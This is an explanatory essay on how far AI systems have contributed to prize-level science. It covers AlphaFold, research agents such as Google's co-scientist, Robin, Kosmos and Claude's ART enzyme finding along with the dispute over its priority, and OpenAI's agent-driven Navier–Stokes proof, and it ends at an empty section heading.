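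*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the team's own account, reports that AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in the fourteenth round, CASP14. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 protein domains (compact sections of a protein), counting the best of the five predictions that each group could submit. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. The official ranking adds up how many standard deviations each group stood above the average on every target. CASP's *TS Analysis* gives AlphaFold 2 a total of 244.0, against 90.8 for the runner-up, the group of David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize for different work.

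People helped produce these predictions at CASP14. DeepMind entered the "human" category, in which people may intervene, and a researcher checked each prediction before submission. Most were submitted unchanged, but the exceptions were sometimes important. One target was an RNA polymerase, an enzyme 2,180 residues long. When the system folded one section of it alone, the prediction scored only 16.6. The researchers noticed the system's low confidence, predicted the sections using related sequences found for the whole enzyme, and fed several of the results back in as templates, which raised that section's score to 83.3. They then retrained the network on longer stretches of protein, after which it scored 82.3 without help.

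### Whether AlphaFold solved protein folding

The CASP organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, declared in their report *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021) that the problem of computing protein structures from sequences was solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". They also called it probably the first serious scientific problem that AI had solved.

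Some scientists objected that AlphaFold 2 needs the sequences of related proteins from other species, whereas a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and the other organisers replied that on the hardest targets in 2020 accuracy did not fall when there were fewer related sequences, although they acknowledged that DeepMind's larger sample did show a drop. Another objection was that the program predicts the final shape without explaining how the protein reaches it. The organisers doubted that a solution had to include a folding pathway, and pointed out that people had designed many proteins that fold successfully without designing their pathways. This seems a fair defence of the prediction, but AlphaFold 2 still doesn't explain the physics of why a protein folds as it does.

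AlphaFold 2 also did more than look up known structures. The archive contains only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of atoms, and the program got the details right for proteins unlike any in the archive. In some cases it correctly placed the residues that hold a zinc atom, although its calculation included no zinc. For one CASP14 protein, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the experimenters' own structure did.

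### What the Nobel committee rewarded

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the 2024 chemistry prize to David Baker "for computational protein design" and the other half jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind "for protein structure prediction" (*They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures*, 2024). Hassabis and Jumper therefore received a quarter each. Baker's half was for the reverse of structure prediction, choosing a shape and finding a sequence that folds into it. His group had designed a protein unlike any in nature by 2003, long before AlphaFold existed.

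AlphaFold itself received no share of the prize. The Academy credits Hassabis and Jumper with developing an AI model to solve a 50-year-old problem, which makes the program their tool. The rest of the team received no share either. The main 2021 paper has 34 authors, and at most three people can share a science prize.

The award came only four years after CASP14, partly because AlphaFold had become useful quickly. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the residues in human proteins, while AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. By the time of the prize, more than two million people in 190 countries had used it, according to Utrecht University's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024 for AlphaFold2 and protein design* (2024).

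The 2024 physics prize was also linked to AI, but it honoured people for helping to create AI, not for a discovery made by an AI system. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won it for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. In the 1980s, they used ideas from physics to build networks that could store and learn patterns.

### A narrow system and a prize-level result

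AlphaFold shows more clearly than the theorem prover EQP that a system can produce prize-level results without general intelligence. Protein structure prediction was among the best-known problems in biology, yet AlphaFold can't read a paper, plan an experiment or choose which protein is worth studying.

People had already done much of the work that AlphaFold depended on. Biologists had stated the problem precisely decades earlier and had since measured the structures in the Protein Data Bank. Rothman (2023) acknowledges that AlphaFold relied on these measurements in *Starting at Go*, his commentary on an earlier award to Hassabis and Jumper. CASP supplied an agreed score and a fresh set of unseen proteins every two years. DeepMind's engineers could therefore train a network on known structures and test whether each change to its design helped.

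The prize doesn't show that such results require a generally intelligent machine, whether the credit belongs to AlphaFold or to its engineers. If AlphaFold did the prize-level work, then a narrow system can do it. The Academy's wording fits the other view, that the engineers did the work and AlphaFold was only their instrument. On that view, the prize is evidence of the engineers' abilities and only weak evidence of the program's.

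Narrow systems may not succeed in other areas of science, because few problems come with 100,000 worked examples and a score that a computer can calculate. Nobody has such an archive for the causes of Alzheimer's disease, for instance, and researchers disagree even about what a good explanation would look like. A system like AlphaFold would be much less likely to produce a breakthrough there, so a breakthrough by an AI system would be stronger evidence of broader abilities.

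### Structure prediction and drugs since then

The 2020 system is now old technology. DeepMind did not enter the 2022 round of CASP, where most of the leading groups built on AlphaFold 2. Researchers had already turned from single proteins to what they bind to. In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the joint structure of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisation of that year's round, which also covered RNA, complexes of proteins with small molecules, and proteins that take more than one shape. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion released Boltz-2, an open model that also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds. Its developers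 reported accuracy close to that of physics simulations in a thousandth of the computing time or less.

There is reasonable evidence that predicted structures help chemists find molecules worth pursuing. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Jiankun Lyu and colleagues used AlphaFold 2's predictions for two receptors to search large libraries of molecules by computer, then tested hundreds of the candidates in the laboratory. About as many worked as when the team searched with experimental structures. Earlier studies had suggested a worse result, because the predictions had often done poorly at picking out molecules already known to bind.

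To work as a medicine, a molecule that binds to a protein also has to reach the right tissue without poisoning the patient, and the protein it blocks has to matter to the disease. AlphaFold doesn't predict whether a molecule will meet these conditions, and most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to apply this technology, and in January 2025 he expected its first drugs to be in trials by the end of that year. A year later, he changed the date to the end of 2026.

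### The Nobel Prizes of 2025 and 2026

Judging by their citations, none of the 2025 or 2026 science prizes rewarded work in which AI played an important part. The 2025 prizes went to research on the immune system, quantum effects in electric circuits, and porous materials called metal–organic frameworks, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Trio wins chemistry Nobel for new form of molecular architecture* (2025). The 2026 medicine prize was for optogenetics, a way of controlling cells with light, according to the Hindustan Times' *Francis Halzen wins 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2026). NDTV's *Nobel Prize In Chemistry 2026 Awarded To Henri B Kagan, Kenso Soai* (2026) reports that the chemistry prize was for work on reactions that favour one of two mirror-image molecules. The economics prizes in those years went to work on growth and on economic shocks.

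The closest case is the 2026 physics prize. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026) honours Francis Halzen for his part in building IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, and in discovering high-energy neutrinos from far outside the solar system. In 2023, IceCube's researchers used deep learning to pick out neutrinos from the Milky Way, but they had published the prize-winning discovery ten years earlier.

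These awards are weak evidence about how much AI contributes to science now, because most of the work they honour predates AlphaFold by a decade or more. Halzen, for example, first proposed looking for neutrinos at the South Pole in 1988.

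## AI-generated hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Since 2025, developers have built research systems on general-purpose language models. Unlike AlphaFold, these systems can read papers in many fields, propose explanations and suggest experiments. None has clearly made a prize-level discovery, and their best-known results are fairly modest. In several cases people had already found much of the answer, so it is hard to tell how much the system contributed.

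### How Google's AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as a group of agents that all run on the company's Gemini models but have different instructions. A scientist types in a research goal, along with any constraints, such as which laboratory methods are available. A supervisor agent then divides up the work:

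- The generation agent searches the web for relevant papers and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
- The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for errors and looks for earlier papers that already proposed it.
- The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
- The evolution agent combines, simplifies or reworks the leading hypotheses.
- The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system can remove duplicates.
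- The meta-review agent looks for recurring weaknesses in the reviews and debates, and passes what it finds to the other agents.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard formula, the gap between two ratings gives each side's expected chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above its rival should win about 76% of the time, and it loses more points for a defeat than it gains for a win. A language model picks the winner after a simulated debate, whereas in chess the position on the board determines the result. The ratings therefore reflect the model's judgments of which hypotheses are convincing, and a false hypothesis can still be rated highly.

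Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system used more computing time. Human experts, who compared its output with that of three ordinary language models on 11 goals, were less impressed. They gave the system an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best, 4 is worst, and random ranking would average 2.5. The system still ranked ahead of the other three, but Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was too small to support reliable conclusions.

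### The gene-transfer case

The system's most famous test concerned the spread of antibiotic resistance. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA in bacterial genomes that spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only some bacteria. A cf-PICI has genes for its own head but not for a tail, yet Penadés's group kept finding cf-PICIs in different species.

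The group had worked out that cf-PICIs occur in so many species because their heads can leave a cell without tails and then pick up tails from various phages, including ones that infect other species. Before publishing this, the researchers asked Google's system how cf-PICIs had spread so widely. Within two days, it produced a top-ranked hypothesis that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts. Penadés told the BBC that the research had taken his group about ten years, and that he had written to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it didn't. Much of that decade had gone into experiments, which the system did not do.

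The published literature already contained most of the answer. In 2023 the group had reported, in the title of a paper, that these elements steal phage tails to spread. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had been given this paper. When the researchers wrote it, they thought an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found it could also use tails floating outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

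The system therefore had to combine the pieces and drop a restriction that the experts had assumed. That is useful, since this assumption had held the experts up. But the researchers had supplied the question, and someone who knows that these elements steal tails has few plausible answers to how they reach new species. A much weaker system might have found this one too, so the case is only modest evidence of an ability to make discoveries. Outsiders can't rule out a leak of the unpublished result, but a leak isn't needed to explain what happened.

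### Leukaemia drugs in a dish

Gottweis and colleagues also asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions for testing on cells, and three reduced the cells' survival. One of these, binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations in most of the leukaemia cell lines. However, it had helped little in an earlier trial on patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatments. The system suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which is a different hypothesis that experiments on cells cannot test.

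In a harder test, the researchers asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the list, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect on non-cancerous comparison cells took 180. This gap is promising, because a useful drug has to harm the cancer more than the patient. But halving the growth of two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, and doses that high would have harmed the comparison cells more than the leukaemia cells. The system also proposed seven drug combinations, but only two had a reinforcing effect in both cell lines the researchers used.

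It would help to know how many drugs would have worked if the specialists had chosen them without the system. How the projects were selected also matters, because scientists had entered at least 203 research goals by February 2025 and the paper reports laboratory tests for three projects.

The third project was on liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue in the liver. The system proposed three targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis and that he saw nothing new in the result.

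*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) examines how much this sort of evidence can support. It concludes that Google's system "generated candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". In vitro tests are done in laboratory glassware, outside a living body. The summary is fair, but the result it describes is still far from a new treatment.

### Robin and dry macular degeneration

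In May 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, presented a system that also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. *Robin* (2025) describes how the developers applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In people with the disease, a layer of cells behind the retina deteriorates. This layer normally swallows the worn-out tips that light-sensing cells shed every day.

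Robin's literature agents read papers on the disease and proposed helping these cells swallow more. They then listed drugs that might do so, including some that block an enzyme called ROCK. People tested drugs from the list on cells in a dish. An agent named Finch analyzed the measurements, and Robin used the results to propose another round of drugs. The best compound tested was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. Robin also proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells. The measurements showed increased activity in a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, which might help explain the drug's effect.

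The developers credit Robin with the hypotheses, the experimental plans, the data analysis and the main figures. People chose the disease, ran every experiment and wrote up the work. Finch relied heavily on carefully worded instructions from specialists for reliable analysis. Robin therefore automated most of the steps between choosing a disease and testing a drug for it, though with expert help that is hard to measure.

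The idea was only partly new. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a form of the disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the retina. *Robin* claims only to be the first to propose them for the dry form on the basis of their effect on how retinal cells swallow debris, and it attributes the system's hypotheses to "synthesizing insights already present in the scientific literature". Connecting an approved drug with a neglected disease could still help many patients, but these experiments show only that the drug changes how cells behave in a dish, not that it slows vision loss.

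### Kosmos and the accuracy of its reports

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, followed Robin with Kosmos in November 2025. Kosmos works from a dataset and a goal that a scientist supplies, rather than proposing drugs for people to test. It spends up to 12 hours alternating between analyzing data and reading papers. According to *Kosmos* (2025), the system typically reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code per run before it writes a report.

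Its developers measured how often these reports are right, which few others have done. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked independent scientists to mark each one as supported, refuted or unsure. For a statement about data, the scientists ran their own analysis of the same question. For a statement about the literature, they looked for papers that confirmed or contradicted it. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate overall, but the rate depended on the kind of statement:

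| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis and interpretation | 57.9% |

A discovery would normally be a statement of the last kind, and Kosmos was wrong or unclear on about two in five of those. If a conclusion depended on five statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being accurate, and the errors were independent, all five would be accurate only about 32% of the time. The test was also lenient in one respect, because a second analysis of faulty data can reproduce a false result, so the evaluators could mark a statement as supported when a new experiment would have refuted it.

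*Kosmos* lists seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system had not accessed during its runs, and the developers present the other four as new. They also report that collaborating scientists estimated that a single long run did work that would have taken them six months. This is the scientists' own estimate, and time saved is weak evidence of how important the findings are.

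### Claude and the ART enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic reported the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*. The company said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists had asked for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Cells normally copy DNA into RNA. Biologists use reverse transcriptases as tools, including for editing genomes. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that they tried a language model because conventional programs search DNA databases only for features that people have specified in advance. Anything odd in some other way goes unnoticed until an expert happens to look at it, and the databases are now far too large for experts to look through.

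About 950 agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for 21 hours. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that they identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, one agent sent another to examine the DNA just in front of an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and noted in its log that the region contained an array of repeats. The scientists' instructions had not mentioned repeats. The agent then counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

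Anthropic calls the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in phages and consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, cells copy the array into short RNAs, which guide a cutting protein to matching DNA. But ART has no genes for CRISPR's proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR.

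Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Their experiments indicated that cells copy the ART array into a set of distinct short RNAs. Other researchers had already published measurements of a phage that infects staphylococci, and these showed that the array is very active during infection. Fifteen minutes after the phage entered the cell, the short RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from its DNA. This is good evidence that the array does something, but the team had not shown what the RNAs do, whether they interact with the enzyme, or even that the enzyme is active. The 28 October version of Anthropic's announcement still described the system's function as unknown.

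On the day of the announcement, Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new gene-editing mechanism, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The experiments support calling the finding preliminary much better than they support calling it a possible new gene-editing mechanism. Amodei also acknowledged that a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar but distinct system.

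The enzyme was also already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described a reverse transcriptase of this kind in a phage called MarsHill, along with a non-coding region beside it. Claude's contribution appears to be recognising that the region contains an array of repeats, and that the array, the enzyme and the neighbouring gene belong together.

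### The Copenhagen group's claim

Even that addition is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article from The New York Times, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been sharing his team's research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. Mestre says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which draws on the same article. The group identified the RNAs by analysing data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves.

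Mestre had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that the company used those drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

Mestre could be right that his group was first even if Claude never had access to his drafts. Dated drafts and laboratory records could settle who was first, but it is much harder to find out whether his work influenced Claude. The best evidence that it didn't is the record of the search, in which an agent read the DNA and picked out the repeats. Yoon and colleagues also traced this behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. Both groups had access to the same public data, so they could easily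 have noticed the same pattern. But Anthropic's own staff analysed the search record, and it can't rule out that something in the training data made the model more inclined to treat this family of enzymes as interesting.

An outside auditor could better check for a leak by searching the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts. Someone could also rerun the search for repeats with a capable model from a company that never had his files. If that model found the same repeats, the suspicion of a leak would matter much less.

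The dispute exposes a wider problem with testing AI on unpublished discoveries. Penadés's test of Google's system, like CASP's tests of AlphaFold, depended on keeping the answer private. Scientists now routinely paste drafts, data and half-formed ideas into commercial AI systems, so an unpublished finding may still have reached the developer of the system being tested. Even if the developer never trains on it, outsiders have to take the company's word for that.

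### Why experiments take longer than proofs

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and that some of them outperformed designs by human experts. According to TNW's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*, the company believes AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics, where people can check answers quickly, and more slowly in the life sciences, where checking is expensive. For example, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that the binders for a synthetic protein called BBF-14 attached only weakly, and it took laboratory measurements to establish that.

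In the leukaemia experiments, the researchers had to expose the cells to each drug for 72 to 96 hours, and they repeated each experiment three times. Tests in patients can take much longer, because people with a slow disease may need a year or more of treatment before doctors can see a difference.

Even large clinical trials can leave the evidence unclear. Two trials of the drug pegcetacoplan, OAKS and DERBY, had the same design and each enrolled more than 600 patients with an advanced form of dry macular degeneration. After a year, the drug had significantly slowed the damage in OAKS, but its effect in DERBY narrowly missed statistical significance. Ripasudil would have to pass tests like these before anyone could say that Robin had found a treatment.

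The strongest clinical result so far for an AI-generated hypothesis is probably from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is much better evidence than an effect on cells. But the trial was short, its main purpose was to test safety, and each treatment group had fewer than 20 patients. Insilico's tools were also specialised, so a success would be weaker evidence of general abilities than a success by Claude or Google's system.

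Recognition takes even longer. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues noticed strange repeats, now known as CRISPR, in the DNA of a common gut bacterium, but did not know what they were for. In 2007 other researchers showed that CRISPR protects bacteria against phages. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna published the programmable cutting tool in 2012 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2020, 33 years after Ishino's paper. Ishino did not share the prize. ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, and most odd stretches of DNA never become nearly as important. If ART does, the prize may well go to whoever works out its function.

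### Whether any of these results is near a Nobel Prize

No Nobel committee has publicly judged any of these results worthy of a prize. Nominations stay secret for 50 years, so outsiders wouldn't know if someone had proposed one. The developers are cautious where they discuss the evidence directly. Gottweis and colleagues call the validation of their system's hypotheses preliminary, and Amodei used the same word for ART. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing and the most eminent outside scientist to comment on ART, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and said the finding "merits further investigation" in remarks that Anthropic released.

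## The Navier–Stokes problem: 10,000 agents and a dispute

AI systems have come much closer to a major prize in mathematics, where checking is faster. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. When the Clay institute chose these problems in 2000, the Fields medallist Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*. Two mathematicians working in the same area questioned how OpenAI had got its proof, and in November they released what would be a stronger result.

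### What a singularity is

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. They describe its velocity u, which has a speed and a direction at every point. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = Δu − ∇p + f

∇·u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. Its second term accounts for the fluid carrying its own velocity along as it moves. On the right, Δu is the effect of viscosity, or internal friction, which pulls each parcel towards the average velocity of its surroundings. The term −∇p is the push from high pressure to low, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out.

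A flow is smooth if its velocity has no jumps or sharp corners at any scale. As Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Coax Fluid Equations Into Nonphysical Solutions* (2022) explains, mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever. If it doesn't, it forms a singularity, or "blows up", which means that the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so a singularity would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

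The danger comes from the term (u·∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by itself. The much simpler equation dy/dt = y² has the same feature. If y starts at 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against this growth by smoothing out differences in speed.

The energy of the flow is also limited, but this doesn't rule out infinite speed. If a whirl becomes twice as fast and half as wide in every direction, its energy per unit of volume quadruples but its volume falls to an eighth, so its total energy halves. A flow can therefore concentrate into ever smaller and faster whirls without running out of energy. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but he couldn't show that these stay smooth.

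Without viscosity, the equations become the Euler equations, which are over 250 years old and which mathematicians study as a step toward the harder problem. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof ‘Blows Up’ Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022) reports on a 177-page computer-assisted proof by Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou that a version of the Euler equations can blow up for a fluid in a cylinder. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes the cylinder's solid wall, so the case of a fluid filling all of space remained open.

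### Four ways to settle the problem

The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, contains four statements. A proof of any one of them would settle the problem:

- A: In infinite space with no outside force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever.
- B: The same is true in a periodic box, where fluid that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side.
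- C: In infinite space, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts forever.
- D: The same breakdown can happen in a periodic box.

In infinite space, the starting flow and the force must also fade quickly with distance, and the solution must have finite energy.

A and C could both be true, because only C allows a force. A fluid might always stay smooth when no force acts on it but develop a singularity under certain smooth forces. A singularity without any force would prove C and refute A, because a force of zero counts as smooth. The example that OpenAI's agents found uses a force, so if it is correct, it proves C but leaves A open.

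In the example, the fluid starts at rest. Lei and Ren (2026) state in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* that the force is smooth at all times, including the moment of the singularity, and acts only within a bounded region. The fluid's energy stays finite, but as the time t approaches 1, its maximum speed grows at least as fast as a constant times (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a small positive number.

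Suppose a smooth solution with the same start and the same force lasted forever. Smooth solutions of this kind are unique, so it would match the example before t = 1. Its speed would then grow without limit as t approached 1, which is impossible for a smooth solution that continues past that time. So no such solution exists, as C requires. The example also implies D, because its motion stays within a bounded region. Shrinking a flow and speeding it up to match preserves the form of the equations, so a small enough copy fits inside a periodic box without touching the copies in neighbouring boxes.

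### The vortex and the ripples around it

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner. Fluid flows out along the axis in both directions, and more comes in from the sides to replace it. The incoming fluid spins faster as it nears the axis, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, rewrote the proof in two papers to make it easier to follow. The first, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, gives the proportions of the vortex. If λ is the width of its core, the length is roughly λ^(1−δ) and the speed roughly λ^(−1−δ). Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy of the core is roughly:

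λ² × λ^(1−δ) × λ^(−2−2δ) = λ^(1−3δ)

Since δ is less than 1/200, the core's energy shrinks to zero along with λ, even though the speed becomes infinite. The width shrinks in proportion to the square root of the time left. When the time left falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower, the fluid moves slightly more than ten times as fast, and the core's energy falls to about a tenth. The core's shape changes far more slowly. The core would have to become more than 2²⁰⁰ times narrower for its ratio of length to width to double.

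This vortex doesn't solve the equations by itself. It leaves an error in a ring around the axis, and the error grows without limit as the singularity approaches. Treating the error as an outside force would only show that an infinite force can produce an infinite speed. The hard part of the proof is to make the fluid's own motion cancel the error.

The proof does this by adding small, rapid ripples, called pulses, inside the ring. A ripple's velocity averages to zero, but its effect on momentum doesn't, because the equations multiply velocity by itself. Similarly, a cosine wave averages 0, but its square averages 1/2. The pulses therefore carry momentum across the ring, and with the right strength and direction, they can make up for exactly what the vortex lacks. Each pulse grows by drawing energy from layers of fluid sliding past each other, and then viscosity damps it.

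The pulses can only cancel errors that point within a certain range of directions, which Lei and Ren call a cone. The momentum a pulse carries depends on the square of its strength, which is never negative, so making the pulse stronger increases the momentum but can't reverse its direction. Much of Lei and Ren's first paper is about designing a vortex whose error stays within this cone.

The first pulses leave smaller errors, which later rounds of corrections reduce further. The error that remains near the singularity shrinks faster than any power of λ. This error is the outside force, and it is smooth even though the individual terms in the equations become infinite. The pulses stay inside the ring, so they don't stop the fluid elsewhere from speeding up.

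### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and describes it as "significantly more capable" than its GPT-6 Astra model. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the new model to work on all six open ones, along with some other problems. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem. On Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on A and B and others on C and D. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

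One of the "easier" problems OpenAI had included was whether the Euler equations can blow up. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a singularity that needed no outside force. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising Millennium problem. They moved agents to it from the others, gave them the Euler proof, and switched to a newer version of the model when one became available.

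They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received some of these ideas and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

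The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes, out of 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. OpenAI's announcement reported no solution to the other five Millennium problems, though in October the company said it was close to proving another one, according to The Week. OpenAI had listed all six in advance, so it did not simply pick a success from many unreported attempts. But it moved agents towards the most promising problem during the run, so one success out of six is not a meaningful success rate.

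Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the proof in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share of that would be about $6.5 million. The unreleased model may cost a very different amount to run, and neither figure includes the cost of training it. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls the process "very expensive" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, but adds that such costs tend to fall.

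People chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on one, and arranged for ideas to move between groups. According to OpenAI, though, the agents came up with those ideas, so the people acted more like research managers than co-authors.

### The work of Alpöge and Buckmaster

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had been working together for about a year. Alpöge works for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but did this research in his own time.

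They built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing singularities with an outside force. In a Mastodon post, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that the method builds up a flow by repeatedly adding small, fine ripples. The existing flow amplifies each set until it dominates, and then a finer set is added. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's forces were not completely smooth, but Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI models to extend the method to smooth ones.

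On 15 August they found a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force. According to Scientific American, the result is worthy of any award in mathematics. They released it on the evening of 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, along with results on two related equations, one for fluid seeping through a porous material and the other for flows driven by small differences in density. Two of the three results had Lean proofs, according to RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*.

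Experts disagreed about how far this was from Navier–Stokes. According to RMF24, Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the methods and said he wouldn't be surprised if enough computing power and AI help achieved it. Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey thought repeating the same techniques would not be enough, because viscosity smooths the flow. The pair already had a proposed solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem and were still formalising it, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest*.

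### The two sides of the dispute

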